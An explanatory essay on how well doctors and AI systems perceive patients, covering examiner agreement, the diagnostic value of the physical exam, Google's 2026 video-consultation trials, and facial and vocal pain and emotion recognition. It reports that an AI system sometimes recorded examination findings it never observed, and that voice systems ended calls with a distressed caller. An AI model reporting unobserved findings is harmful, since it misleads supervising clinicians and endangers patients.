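If a physical sign is really there, two doctors who examine the same patient should both find it. Researchers usually measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by luck:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two doctors each examine the same 100 knees for fluid, and each finds it in 20. If they were guessing, they would agree on about 68 knees, mostly because both would say "no fluid". If they agree on 92, kappa is 0.75, which is good. If they agree on 74, kappa is only 0.19.

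*Clinical assessment of effusion in knee osteoarthritis* reports these two values, among others, for the patellar tap, in which the examiner presses on the kneecap to feel whether it is floating on fluid. A third study found a kappa of −0.02, so its examiners agreed no more often than by chance. In one study, examiners who repeated the test didn't agree with their own earlier findings. Agreement on another test, in which the examiner strokes fluid from one side of the knee to the other, ranged from near-perfect to none. The examiners with near-perfect agreement had first standardised their technique, but another group did the same and agreed no better than by chance.

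Doctors may disagree because one of them is less skilled, or because the patient's condition has changed between examinations. Showing them the same video rules out the second explanation. In *Examining Agreement between Clinicians when Assessing Sick Children*, Wagai, Senga and colleagues (2009) showed experts 104 clips of clinical signs and then tested Kenyan health workers on 31 of them. The experts had clearly agreed on only 20 of those 31.

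High agreement can also arise largely by chance. At the Mayo Clinic, pairs of nurses agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether a patient was deteriorating. But most patients were not, and two nurses who each picked 4 per cent of patients at random as deteriorating would agree 92 per cent of the time.

If doctors disagree about whether a sign is present, such as fluid in the knee, a machine trained on their labels learns from unreliable answers. A scan of the knee would provide better ones.

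### Pain, distress and examinations that never happened

Patients have the best information about their own pain, and clinicians often underrate that pain. In 2018 Kate Seers and her colleagues reviewed 80 studies that compared professionals' ratings with patients' own. The professionals usually rated the pain lower, and the gap was larger when the pain was severe. Asking patients a typed question may therefore work better than having a clinician observe them, and software trained on clinicians' pain ratings could learn to underrate pain too.

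A patient's race also affects these judgements. In 2016 Kelly Hoffman and colleagues at the University of Virginia gave 222 white medical students and trainee doctors written descriptions of a Black patient and a white patient. About half of the participants believed at least one false statement about biological differences, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who held more of these beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower and recommended less appropriate treatment. Because participants only read descriptions, the bias affected how they interpreted information, not whether they could detect it.

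Doctors also let emotional clues pass. In 2000, Wendy Levinson and colleagues analysed recordings of 116 visits to American surgeons and primary care physicians. In just over half of the visits, the patient gave at least one clue to a worry or other personal concern. Surgeons responded helpfully to 38 per cent of emotional clues and primary care physicians to 21 per cent. These figures don't show how much the doctors failed to notice, because a doctor may hear distress and decide not to pursue it when the waiting room is full.

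Clinicians miss some signs because they don't look for them. In *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors*, Verghese, Charlton and colleagues (2015) collected 208 accounts of mistakes involving the physical examination. According to Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam*, the clinician didn't do the examination in 63 per cent of these cases. In 14 per cent the clinician found the right sign but misinterpreted it, and in 11 per cent the clinician missed a relevant sign or didn't look for it. The mistakes led to a missed or delayed diagnosis in 76 per cent of the cases.

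These percentages can't show how often doctors skip an examination. According to Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam*, the researchers surveyed 5,000 physicians, asking for first-hand stories. This method favors memorable omissions that a colleague later discovered and excludes signs that everybody missed. Still, the accounts suggest that a machine could improve on some clinicians simply by doing the same checks every time. *Diagnostic Errors and the Bedside Clinical Examination* (Clark, Derakhshan and Desai, 2018) reports that inadequate history-taking and examination are the leading cause of diagnostic errors, and perhaps cause most of them.

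### How much do looking and touching add?

Errors in the examination matter only if the examination contributes to the diagnosis. *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975) describes an attempt to measure that contribution in 80 medical outpatients. The doctors wrote down a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after the examination. Two months later, the team compared these with the final diagnosis. The letter and history had been enough to make the diagnosis in 66 patients. The examination was useful in seven, and laboratory tests in another seven.

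Internists, specialists in adult medicine, later ran a similar study on 80 other outpatients and got much the same result. In *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), from India, the history led to 77 of 98 diagnoses. Doctors give the examination more weight than it had in these studies. In *Comparative Value of Clinical Information in Making a Diagnosis* (2004), 239 American physicians divided 100 points between the three sources and gave the examination about 20.

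| | History | Examination | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampton and colleagues, 80 outpatients | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| The same, with 40 excluded patients added | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| Internists, 80 outpatients | 76% | 12% | 11% |
| Doctors' own estimate | 59% | 20% | 21% |

The second row is a recalculation that includes 40 patients Hampton and colleagues left out because their family doctors had already diagnosed high blood pressure from a physical sign. Crediting those 40 diagnoses to the examination raises its share from 9 to 39 per cent, so the choice of patients greatly affects the answer. The higher share doesn't necessarily favour human doctors, though, since an automatic cuff can measure blood pressure without a doctor.

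The share of diagnoses credited to the history also reflects some seeing and touching. The referral letters came from doctors who may have examined the patient, and two of the letters mentioned heart murmurs. The clinic doctor could also see and hear the patient while taking the history, and signs such as breathlessness could have influenced the diagnosis the doctor wrote down before the formal examination. These studies therefore don't show that a typed conversation would have led to 80 per cent of the diagnoses.

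The examination can be useful even when it doesn't suggest the diagnosis. In *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988), a study of 119 primary care visits, doctors had usually thought of the correct diagnosis as soon as they heard the patient's main complaint. The examination suggested few new diagnoses but helped rule out wrong ones. Similarly, the internists' average confidence in the correct diagnosis rose from 7.1 to 8.2 out of 10 after they examined the patient.

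An average also gives every diagnosis the same weight. Correcting a diagnosis from a suspected blood clot to arthritis of the knee, as the examination did for one of Hampton's patients, counts as much as finding a condition that would have killed the patient that day. If the examination changed only one diagnosis in 100 but saved that patient's life, it would be credited with 1 per cent of diagnoses, and one patient in 100 would die at a clinic that stopped doing it. Hampton and colleagues warned that their results didn't apply to emergencies, where physical signs may be decisive.

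People ill enough to be in hospital are closer to that situation. *Physical examination in the care of medical inpatients* reviewed the records of 100 patients admitted under one doctor's care in 28 days. A panel agreed that 26 had a pivotal physical finding, one that substantially affected their care. Many of these findings led specialists to operate or do another invasive procedure urgently. The study covers only that doctor's patients, and the doctor wrote the paper and chose which findings to put to the panel. Even so, 26 per cent is much more than the 9 to 12 per cent in the outpatient studies.

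Some examinations are also valuable because they are good at distinguishing a dangerous condition from a harmless one. Dizziness usually comes from a harmless disorder of the inner ear, but occasionally from a stroke. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes how a trained clinician can tell them apart by looking for three abnormal eye movements. The clinician has to know which movements to look for, so an average doctor may get much less from the examination than an expert.

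### Which clinician should a machine have to match?

The right comparison depends on the claim. If a hospital wants to know whether patients would be better off with a machine, it should compare the machine with the clinicians those patients would otherwise see, including the ones who are tired or skip the examination. A village with no doctor might reasonably accept a machine that does worse than an average doctor. But anyone who says that machines perceive patients better than people do should test the machines against the best clinicians, since average performance doesn't show what people can do.

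Seniority doesn't reliably identify those clinicians. At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers confirmed 68 per cent of the suspected deteriorations reported by nurses in their first year and 79 per cent of those reported by more experienced nurses. But in Flanders, experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of their juniors. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that intuition improves only with good feedback, which a family doctor may not get if a child recovers or goes to another hospital. Researchers would have to identify the best clinicians by their results and then test them again on new patients, because the top scorer in a group of 50 has probably been lucky as well as skilful.

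The comparison must also count false alarms. Using gut feeling, the Flemish doctors picked out 13 of the 21 seriously ill children and raised 107 false alarms. A machine with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent would find about 17 of them but raise about 387 false alarms. It would seem more perceptive only because it flagged more children. Researchers could compare the two fairly by adjusting the machine until it raised 107 false alarms and then counting how many seriously ill children it found.

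Rare, dangerous cases should be counted separately, since a machine could do well on average by being right about thousands of colds. A fair test would also have to be very large because these cases are so rare. Only 6 of the 3,369 Flemish children whose doctors thought they were not seriously ill had a serious infection. If a machine found four of those six and the doctors' gut feelings found two, the difference could easily be luck. A trial in similar clinics would need about 56,000 children judged not seriously ill to include 100 with a serious infection.

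## Can AI match doctors at seeing and hearing patients over video?

In two trials reported in 2026, Google compared AI systems with doctors in video consultations with people acting as patients. Both trials were far too small to test performance on rare, dangerous illness. In the first, reported in May, the doctors did better. In August, a newer system outscored a different group of doctors, with its biggest lead in perceiving and examining patients. That lead could mean that the system saw and heard more than the doctors did, or that it asked patients to do more in front of the camera.

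### Doctors against the AI co-clinician

Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested a system called AI co-clinician. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of large language models, and talks with a patient while receiving continuous sound and video. Doctors at two American teaching hospitals wrote 20 cases, such as asthma, shingles and a torn shoulder tendon, in which something the patient shows or does matters for the diagnosis. Ten trainee doctors played the patients, because it takes medical knowledge to act out the right responses to an examination.

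Each case went to one of three primary care physicians, to AI co-clinician, to a cut-down version of it, and to GPT-Realtime, an OpenAI voice model that could request still frames from the video. Half the cases were run again with a different actor, making 30 consultations in each of the four arms and 120 in all. The trainees scored each consultation as soon as it ended, using one list specific to the case and another shared by all cases. The case-specific lists covered seven areas, five of which appear below with the total.

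| | Doctors | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging urgency | 92% | 92% | 55% |
| History-taking | 93% | 80% | 48% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 75% | 38% |
| Checking for danger signs | 87% | 67% | 20% |
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% | 18% |
| All seven areas | 85% | 69% | 35% |

The doctors equalled or beat AI co-clinician in every area. On the general list, the trainees gave the doctors 84 per cent for their lists of possible diagnoses and AI co-clinician 73 per cent. These percentages are marks for quality on a five-point scale, not the share of diagnoses that were correct.

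The Decoder reported that AI co-clinician matched or beat the doctors in 68 of 140 areas, seven in each of the 20 cases. It tied with them in 49 areas and did better in 19, while the doctors did better in the other 72.

A doctor examining a patient over video has to tell them what to do and watch the result. AI co-clinician could sometimes do this well. It asked a patient with asthma to demonstrate his inhaler and noticed that he hadn't shaken it, held it too far from his mouth and breathed in at the wrong moment. It then coached him through the correct technique. When another patient complained of upper back pain, the system guided him through a shoulder strength test that revealed a torn tendon.

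The system also made mistakes a doctor would be unlikely to make. While examining the eye movements of a patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease that makes muscles tire quickly, it told the patient to "follow my finger", though it has no finger. In a case of pancreatitis, the actor pointed to the navel and the system took this for the upper abdomen. It often left out useful parts of an examination or gave instructions too vague for the patient to follow.

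More dangerously, the system sometimes reported findings it had never observed, including sounds that a doctor would need a stethoscope to hear. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion" and attribute it to the way language models predict what is likely to come next. If a patient's story suggests pneumonia, crackles in the lungs are a likely next detail, whether or not anyone has listened for them. A supervising doctor may notice when a finding is missing from the notes and check for it, but has no reason to check when the system has invented one. Shah and colleagues recommend that systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred.

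The trial had weaknesses that could have favoured the doctors. The trainees didn't know which AI system they were talking to, but they knew when they were talking to a doctor. All three doctors worked at teaching hospitals and knew that researchers were comparing them with machines, so they may have been more careful than usual. When two trainees played the same case, they ranked the doctors and machines fairly consistently on physical examination, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement), but they didn't agree on how well each had dealt with the patient's concerns, where the correlation was −0.06.

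### How three agents share a consultation

In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Google system, AMIE (Video). AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversation. Earlier versions worked by text, but AMIE (Video) can see and hear the patient.

A video consultation makes conflicting demands on an AI system. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, explain that careful reasoning takes time, but long pauses damage a patient's trust. AI co-clinician had divided the work between a Talker, which spoke to the patient, and a Planner, which decided what to find out next. AMIE (Video) adds a third agent for perception, and all three work at the same time:

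1. The Talker listens until the patient stops speaking, then answers aloud. To answer quickly, it does little reasoning and looks at only the last five seconds of video.
2. The Perception agent uses a more powerful model to study a longer stretch of sound and video. It keeps a running list of what it finds, so a dry cough in the first minute is still on the list in the eighth.
3. The Planner keeps a summary of the case, the possible diagnoses and a set of goals, such as finding out when the chest pain began or asking the patient to raise an arm. It updates these at most once every ten seconds.
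4. When the Talker next speaks, it reads the latest list and the latest goals without waiting for the other two agents to finish.

Digital Health Insights' *What happens when AI diagnostic tools start hearing and seeing patients?* (2026) describes how the agents assessed a patient with neck and shoulder pain. AMIE asked him to turn his head, and the Perception agent recorded that he couldn't turn it fully and looked uncomfortable. AMIE then asked him to raise his arms and noticed that he couldn't complete the movement. The system used these observations to support a diagnosis of muscle and joint strain.

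The older design was slow because its agents worked in sequence. If the Planner works in the background instead, the Talker can reply without waiting for it. Nagda and colleagues found that working in parallel cut the average delay per turn from 21.4 to 2.6 seconds in simulated consultations where another AI played the patient. They updated the older design to a newer Gemini model to make the comparison fairer.

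However, the Talker may act on goals that are several seconds out of date. Nagda and colleagues reduce this risk by having the Planner set broad goals that change slowly, and by instructing the Talker on how to handle mismatches. AMIE still depends on taking turns, so it can't speak up just because of something it sees, as a doctor could if a patient started bending the wrong knee.

### The August trial

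Nagda and colleagues tested 100 cases in three arms: AMIE by video, AMIE by text, and ten primary care physicians by video. Fifteen professional actors played the patients in the 300 consultations. Each case concerned the heart and lungs, the abdomen, the head and throat, the nervous system and mental health, or the muscles and joints. In some cases, the patient's complaint had already cleared up. A separate panel of 20 primary care physicians watched the recordings and scored them on a 20-point list for each case and on general scales.

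| | AMIE by video | AMIE by text | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment plan | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Whole scoring list | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| Correct first diagnosis | 91% | 90% | 77% |

AMIE (Video) beat the doctors in every row, and its consultations lasted about nine minutes, the same as theirs. The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. Chance is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap in perception and examination. The lead in first diagnoses was only just statistically significant, and when the panel counted a diagnosis anywhere in the top three, AMIE's lead of 98 to 90 per cent could have been due to chance. The panel also found that AMIE made nothing up in 93 per cent of its consultations, the same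 share as the doctors.

Google's accounts of the rapport results conflict. The paper's abstract says the actors preferred the doctors for building rapport and partnership, though its results section adds that the difference was not significant. Palepu and Schaekermann's announcement says the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the doctors. The doctors scored 82 per cent on rapport and AMIE scored 81 per cent, which supports neither account. The doctors led on partnership by 74 to 66 per cent, but that difference could also be chance.

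The actors did rate AMIE higher for assessing and explaining their condition. Seven of them described it in interviews as thorough and unhurried but awkward to talk to. Its silences made some wonder whether the connection had failed.

AI's score for examination rose from 51 to 74 per cent in the three months between the two trials, while the doctors' score fell from 73 to 47. The second trial had different doctors, cases, scoring lists and markers. These differences must explain much of the reversal, because doctors didn't become that much worse at examining people in three months.

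The system probably improved too. Nagda and colleagues ran AMIE (Video) on the 20 cases from the May trial, where it scored 87 per cent and beat the older design. But one AI played the patients and another marked the results. The system also received visual signs as text captions, such as a note that the patient was wincing, so this comparison doesn't test vision.

### Seeing or asking?

A system could earn points for perception and examination without perceiving anything. AMIE's text version could neither see nor hear the actors, yet it scored 41 per cent for perception and examination, not far below the doctors who watched them on video. It scored higher than those doctors for guiding patients through an examination, by 51 to 39 per cent. The panel also gave it 30 per cent for its use of live video, which it did not have.

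The scoring list for one case, a woman whose stomach lining was inflamed after two weeks of taking ibuprofen, helps explain this. It has four points for perception and examination:

- observing that she points to the upper middle of her abdomen
- assessing visible discomfort as she describes her symptoms
- checking for tiredness and pallor
- noting that she isn't in severe distress

A generous marker might give a chatbot some credit for asking where the pain is and whether the patient feels tired, while a doctor who saw at a glance that she was neither pale nor in distress could lose points for not saying so. The list therefore measures a mixture of looking, asking and reporting.

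The May trial is further evidence that these scores depend on more than perception. The cut-down version of AI co-clinician received the same sound and video as the full system but had no Planner to decide what to examine, so it had little to look at. It scored 9 per cent for physical examination, compared with 51 per cent for the full system.

Better perception also can't explain most of AMIE's lead in diagnosis. By text, AMIE got the first diagnosis right in 90 per cent of cases, 13 points more than the doctors, and sight and hearing added one point.

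The most informative comparison comes from a pilot study that Nagda and colleagues ran before the main trial. It had only 20 cases, but both AMIE and the doctors saw patients by text, by sound alone and by video. These were their scores for perception and examination:

| | Text | Sound only | Sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 42.5% | 52.1% | 70.4% |
| Doctors | 26.2% | 37.9% | 55.0% |
| AMIE's lead | 16.3 points | 14.2 points | 15.4 points |

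AMIE's lead over the doctors was about the same in all three columns. If AMIE perceived patients better than the doctors did, its lead should have grown when both could see and hear them. Doctors may do badly by text because they are less used to it, but comparing sound with video avoids that problem. Adding video to sound raised AMIE's score by 18 points and the doctors' by 17.

The pilot had only 20 cases, so the doctors' true score by video could be anywhere from about 39 to 71 per cent, and either side could have gained appreciably more from seeing the patient. A Gemini model marked the transcripts and written answers without watching the video. Even so, the results fit the idea that AMIE's advantage came mainly from asking for more and reporting more.

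Nagda and colleagues accept part of this explanation. They say the doctors often relied on questions instead of asking patients to perform movements, perhaps because doctors are used to examining patients in person. They see AMIE's persistence as an opportunity for remote care, but say more research is needed to show whether the extra examinations are worth the patient's time and effort.

They also offer reasons why video didn't improve AMIE's diagnoses. The text version was already close to the maximum score, and they cite the study by Hampton's team, in which doctors settled most outpatient diagnoses from the patient's history. They also hadn't designed the cases to be too hard for a system that only reads text. They suggest that video may matter most when a patient's words conflict with what the video shows, for example when someone names one medicine while holding up a bottle of another.

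Thoroughness is valuable because skipped examinations were the most common fault in the medical errors that Verghese's team collected. If a patient's illness is found because a machine asked her to lift her arms, she is better off whether or not the machine sees better than a doctor. But if thoroughness is the machine's only advantage, a hospital might get much of the same benefit by giving its doctors a checklist.

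### Nystagmus, tremor and mood

Nagda and colleagues tested AMIE's perception more directly with 500 short clips. Team members acted in 217 of them, and the other 283 came from videos of real patients on YouTube and Reddit. Each clip led up to a moment when AMIE had to respond, and a Gemini model graded the response or the reasoning behind it. In one clip, an actor raised a hand and asked what he was showing, and AMIE had to identify the body part and the side.

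The full system scored 59 per cent on average. The Talker alone scored 42 per cent, and adding the Perception agent, which looks at the video for longer, raised that to 58. On swelling and other visible changes in the abdomen, the score rose from 33 to 88 per cent.

The averages combine very different scores for individual signs. AMIE scored 88 per cent on behaviour that shows pain, such as wincing, and 91 per cent on eyelid problems. But it scored only 29 per cent on emotional state, 24 per cent on tremor and 3 per cent on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary eye movement that can reveal a stroke in a dizzy patient.

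Frame rate may be part of the problem. A typical Parkinson's tremor has about four to six cycles a second. A system needs more than two frames per cycle to follow it, so the fastest of these tremors would require more than twelve frames a second. At lower rates, the shaking may appear as a few slightly different hand positions, however intelligent the model is.

Nagda and colleagues tested only versions of their own system on the clips, not doctors, so the results can't show whether doctors are still better at seeing these signs. Trained clinicians would almost certainly recognise nystagmus in more than 3 per cent of clips. It is harder to guess how an ordinary family doctor would do on tremor or mood in a few seconds of poor video.

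The clip scores also reflect both what the system perceived and how it responded. For example, AMIE sometimes noticed that the sound was poor but didn't ask the patient to fix it. The marking was approximate because clinicians had refined the instructions for only 200 of the 500 clips. Nagda and colleagues recommend using these scores to compare versions of a system, not to replace trials with doctors.

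AMIE could do badly on some signs and still win the August trial because the trial included only signs that actors could imitate, which usually rules out nystagmus and rashes. Nagda and colleagues left out skin conditions for this reason, and also excluded children, hospital inpatients and intimate examinations. Actors also follow instructions that make signs easier to notice. The actor playing the woman with the inflamed stomach had to hold her upper abdomen from time to time and grimace when she mentioned nausea, but a frightened patient might try to hide both signs.

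### Cameras off

The ten doctors could see the patients, but Nagda and colleagues asked them to turn their own cameras off because AMIE had no face to show and the doctors' appearance might have affected the ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this made the consultations less realistic and may have made it harder for the doctors to build rapport.

Examinations may also have been harder because patients couldn't see the doctors. On an ordinary video call, a doctor can raise an arm and ask the patient to copy the movement. These doctors had to describe it, and some may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. AMIE had the same restriction, but its designers had built it to work that way. The doctors in the May trial hadn't shown their faces either and still scored 73 per cent for examination, so this can't be the only reason for the low score in August.

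The panel wasn't told who had conducted each consultation, but its members could hear that AMIE's voice was synthetic. Their opinions of AI might have biased their marks in either direction. The same doctor marked all three versions of a case, so differences in strictness between markers couldn't favour one arm, but this also made the synthetic voice easier to recognise by comparison.

Google built AMIE and paid for the August trial, and researchers it employs may own its stock. Google also paid for the May trial, in which the doctors won, so its funding didn't guarantee a flattering result. An outside organisation wrote the August cases, and independent doctors marked them.

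The way the team prepared AMIE raises a more specific concern. During development, the researchers repeatedly tested it on the May cases and their scoring lists. They list complete history-taking and readiness to examine the patient among their main areas of focus, and the August scoring lists rewarded both. The doctors had the 20-case pilot to get used to the format, but no comparable training in what the scoring lists rewarded. After each consultation, AMIE also wrote several drafts of its diagnosis and treatment plan and combined them into one answer.

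The results also depend on which doctors took part. The ten doctors averaged 4.5 years' experience after training, compared with 15 years for the panel that marked them. The trial's confidence intervals account for chance in the selection of the 100 cases, but not fully for chance in the selection of the doctors. A different ten might have asked for many more examinations.

Nagda and colleagues say that AMIE needs testing in real clinics, and they don't claim it is ready for patients. They list the actors, the narrow range of cases, the imperfect blinding and the doctors' cameras among the trial's limitations.

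### Separating sharp eyes from good habits

To test whether AMIE or doctors perceive patients better, researchers would have to keep the choice of examination from affecting the score. They could film real patients in two consultations each, one led by AMIE and one by a doctor. Other doctors and a fresh copy of AMIE would then watch every recording, unable to ask questions, and list the signs they saw and what those signs meant.

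If doctors watching the consultations led by AMIE found as many signs as AMIE did, its advantage in August came from better choices about what to examine. If AMIE found more signs in the same recordings without raising more false alarms, it would be better at seeing and hearing them. Both could have contributed, and the design would show how much each did.

The correct answers should come from something more reliable than a marker's opinion. A motion sensor on the wrist can record a tremor, and an eye tracker can record nystagmus. Some of the people examined should be healthy, to reveal false alarms.

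Google could start with a much cheaper test by showing its 500 clips to doctors. Some of the internet videos may have been in Gemini's training data, so the comparison would also need some new clips. Human markers would be better than another Gemini model. Another quick test would be to repeat the August trial but give the doctors AMIE's list of examinations for each case. If their score rose from 47 per cent to somewhere near 74, that would show that their choice of examinations had held them back, not how well they saw the patients.

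## Can a machine recognise what a patient feels, and must it feel anything itself?

AMIE outscored doctors in Google's August trial but scored only 29 per cent on clips testing whether it could judge a patient's emotional state. Nagda and colleagues also report that the patient actors felt better understood by AMIE's video version than by its text version, so a person can apparently feel understood by a machine that often misjudges emotions.

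A good nurse may recognise that a patient is afraid, respond in a way that seems caring, and feel some of the fear herself. People can do any of these without the others. A tired nurse can say the right words while feeling nothing, and an anxious relative can feel a great deal but misread the patient. Showing that a machine can do one of the three is therefore only weak evidence about whether it can do the other two.

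### Scoring pain from a face

Researchers usually describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of the small muscle movements that make up expressions. Each movement, or action unit (AU), has a number, and a trained person or a program rates its strength, usually from 0 to 5. The best-known pain score, by Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon, uses six of these movements. *SynPAIN* (2025) gives the formula:

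pain score = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

| Action unit | Movement | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| AU4 | Brow lowers | 0 to 5 |
| AU6 | Cheeks rise | 0 to 5 |
| AU7 | Eyelids tighten | 0 to 5 |
| AU9 | Nose wrinkles | 0 to 5 |
| AU10 | Upper lip rises | 0 to 5 |
| AU43 | Eyes close | 0 or 1 |

Raised cheeks and tight eyelids both narrow the eyes, so the formula counts only the stronger of the two. It also counts only the stronger of the nose and upper lip movements. The highest possible score is 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16.

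Suppose a man lowers his brow at strength 3, raises his cheeks at 2, tightens his eyelids at 4, wrinkles his nose at 1, keeps his upper lip still and shuts his eyes. His score is

3 + max(2, 4) + max(1, 0) + 1 = 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9.

Nine out of 16 describes a fairly strong expression of pain, though a stoical patient in agony could score much lower.

Hospitals would most like to use such software for people who can't say they hurt. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, came close to testing that use. They filmed 61 people recovering from surgery in a Beijing intensive care unit, for a minute at a time, while staff scored each patient's pain. Their best program distinguished severe pain from no pain with 84.7 per cent accuracy, and mild pain from no pain with 70.6 per cent. A program that always answered "no pain" would have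 been right 56 and 57 per cent of the time respectively, so theirs was useful for severe pain and much less so for mild pain.

However, the team included only patients who could report pain by speech, gesture or eye contact. They excluded anyone with a breathing tube, deep sedation, dementia or delirium, the patients who would have the most to gain from the program. They also used all 61 patients to choose which facial movements the program would measure, then tested it on the same patients, which probably raised its score.

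The staff who supplied the correct answers also judged patients by their faces, along with their movements, muscle tension and sounds. The program therefore learned to match the judgments of a trained nurse and doctor, and its results could not show that it detected pain they had missed. It may also have learned clinicians' tendency to underrate pain. Better software could still measure facial movements more accurately. *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology* reports that a newer program did much better in critically ill patients than general-purpose tools such as OpenFace, which Cui and colleagues used.

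*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) studied 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. PainChek is an app that scans the face for three seconds to detect nine signs of pain. A person then checks for 33 other signs, such as moaning, guarding part of the body or resisting care. The software can contribute at most 9 of the 42 points, so the study tested a person using an app more than it tested a machine.

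PainChek's scores correlated with those from a standard observation scale at 0.53 when patients were resting and 0.79 after they had moved. At rest, 25 of the 63 patients had pain according to the standard scale, while observers using PainChek put 103 of 120 ratings in the "no pain" band. Two observers using the app agreed on the band 78 per cent of the time, but the kappa was only 0.15 because most ratings fell into the same band. Sampson and colleagues judge PainChek valid and reliable, and its scores rise when a patient moves, as a pain score should. But the standard scale also relies on an observer, so the study can't show which was right about a silent patient lying still.

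### Does a face show what someone feels?

Pain is one of the easier states to recognise from a patient's face. Sampson and colleagues cite research showing that people make fairly similar faces across different painful conditions, and that observers can distinguish these expressions from those of other unpleasant emotions. The evidence for similarly consistent and recognisable expressions of ordinary emotions is much weaker.

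In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on how people express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people also express the same emotion in many ways, and the same face can accompany several emotions or none. Someone may scowl in anger, in concentration or at a bad joke. These patterns also vary with culture and situation. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30 per cent of the time when they are angry. That gives a scowl a sensitivity below 30 per cent as a sign of anger, using the same measure as for crackles in the lungs earlier.

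Measuring faces more accurately would not overcome this objection, because software could measure every movement of a patient's brow perfectly and still have no good reason to conclude that she was angry. Cui and colleagues found a similar problem even with pain, when a young patient in severe pain and an elderly patient in mild pain scored similarly on the relevant facial movements. Doctors who judge emotions from faces have the same difficulty, but they can also ask patients how they feel.

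The usual reply is that nobody has to judge from the face alone. A grimace means more when a doctor has just pressed on the patient's abdomen, and a patient's words, tone and posture can rule out some explanations. *CBT-Audio* (2026) offers some support. It compared how well AI models estimated patients' distress in recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy from a transcript, from the sound, or from both. In its case studies, sound helped most when a patient's words suggested one level of distress and the voice another.

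The most direct comparison with clinicians also used several signals. The University of Tsukuba's *New Technology Reduces Physicians' Empathy Burden with Emotion Recognition AI* describes a system that combines a patient's voice, the conversation, and heart rate and breathing measured without contact. Experienced physicians held consultations with people trained to play cancer patients, who reported their own emotions. The system matched those reports more accurately than the physicians did.

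That result counts against the idea that doctors always read feelings better than machines, but the announcement omits the scores and the number of participants. The system also had heart rate and breathing measurements that the physicians lacked. The people whose emotions were being read were acting out an illness, so the result may not apply to someone who has just learned that her cancer has spread.

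### Pain and depression in a voice

Adding sound to a system helps only if the system uses it. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, tested this with recordings of 51 people holding a hand in near-freezing or warm water. In some recordings the speakers read neutral sentences, so only their voices could reveal pain. In others they said their pain rating aloud.

Seven AI models that accept sound, including models from OpenAI and Google, had to decide whether each speaker was in pain. When the speakers stated their rating, the models scored between 89 and 99.7 per cent. With the neutral sentences, every model scored between 48 and 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. These figures average the accuracy on painful and painless recordings. The models did no better when they heard two clips of the same person reading the same sentence and had to choose which one sounded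 more painful. OpenAI's gpt-realtime chose the second clip all 208 times.

The recordings did contain evidence of pain, such as changes in loudness and pitch. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal signals of one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, shortly after the sound entered it. The classifier detected pain with 74 per cent accuracy, but the evidence faded in the model's deeper layers, where the words became easier to recover. When the researchers measured the vocal cues and added the measurements to the prompt as text, accuracy on the paired clips rose by up to 32 percentage points.

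The models therefore failed at a task that simpler software could partly do, and engineers may be able to fix this without giving a machine a body or feelings. The study doesn't show that doctors would do better, because no doctors listened to the clips. People reading prepared sentences with a hand in cold water may also sound quite different from patients with appendicitis.

Software built for a single condition can do better than a general model. In January 2025 researchers from the company Kintsugi reported in the *Annals of Family Medicine* on a program that screens about 25 seconds of speech for signs of depression. Measured against a standard nine-question form, it had a sensitivity of about 71 per cent and a specificity of about 74 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If one patient in ten has depression, a positive result raises a patient's probability of having it from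 10 to about 23 per cent.

This could help a clinic decide whom to ask about depression, but it is much too weak for a diagnosis. The study also treated the form's result as correct, so the software could at best reproduce what patients had already revealed in their nine answers. It would be more valuable for detecting depression in people who hide it on the form but not in their voice, though the study would count them as false alarms.

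General voice models have particular trouble with quiet states. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) found that performance dropped sharply for emotional numbness, which some people with depression describe. In *MedVoiceBias* (2025), most models recognised the emotion in a patient's voice less than 17 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed among the six emotions tested. Most gave similar advice about surgery whatever the patient's emotion, probably because they couldn't detect it.

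### Hearing distress and ending the call

A system can also recognise distress and fail to act on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four live voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play an emergency dispatcher phoning back after a dropped call. The caller was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. A dispatcher should send someone to check, but each system ended the call in all five of its attempts.

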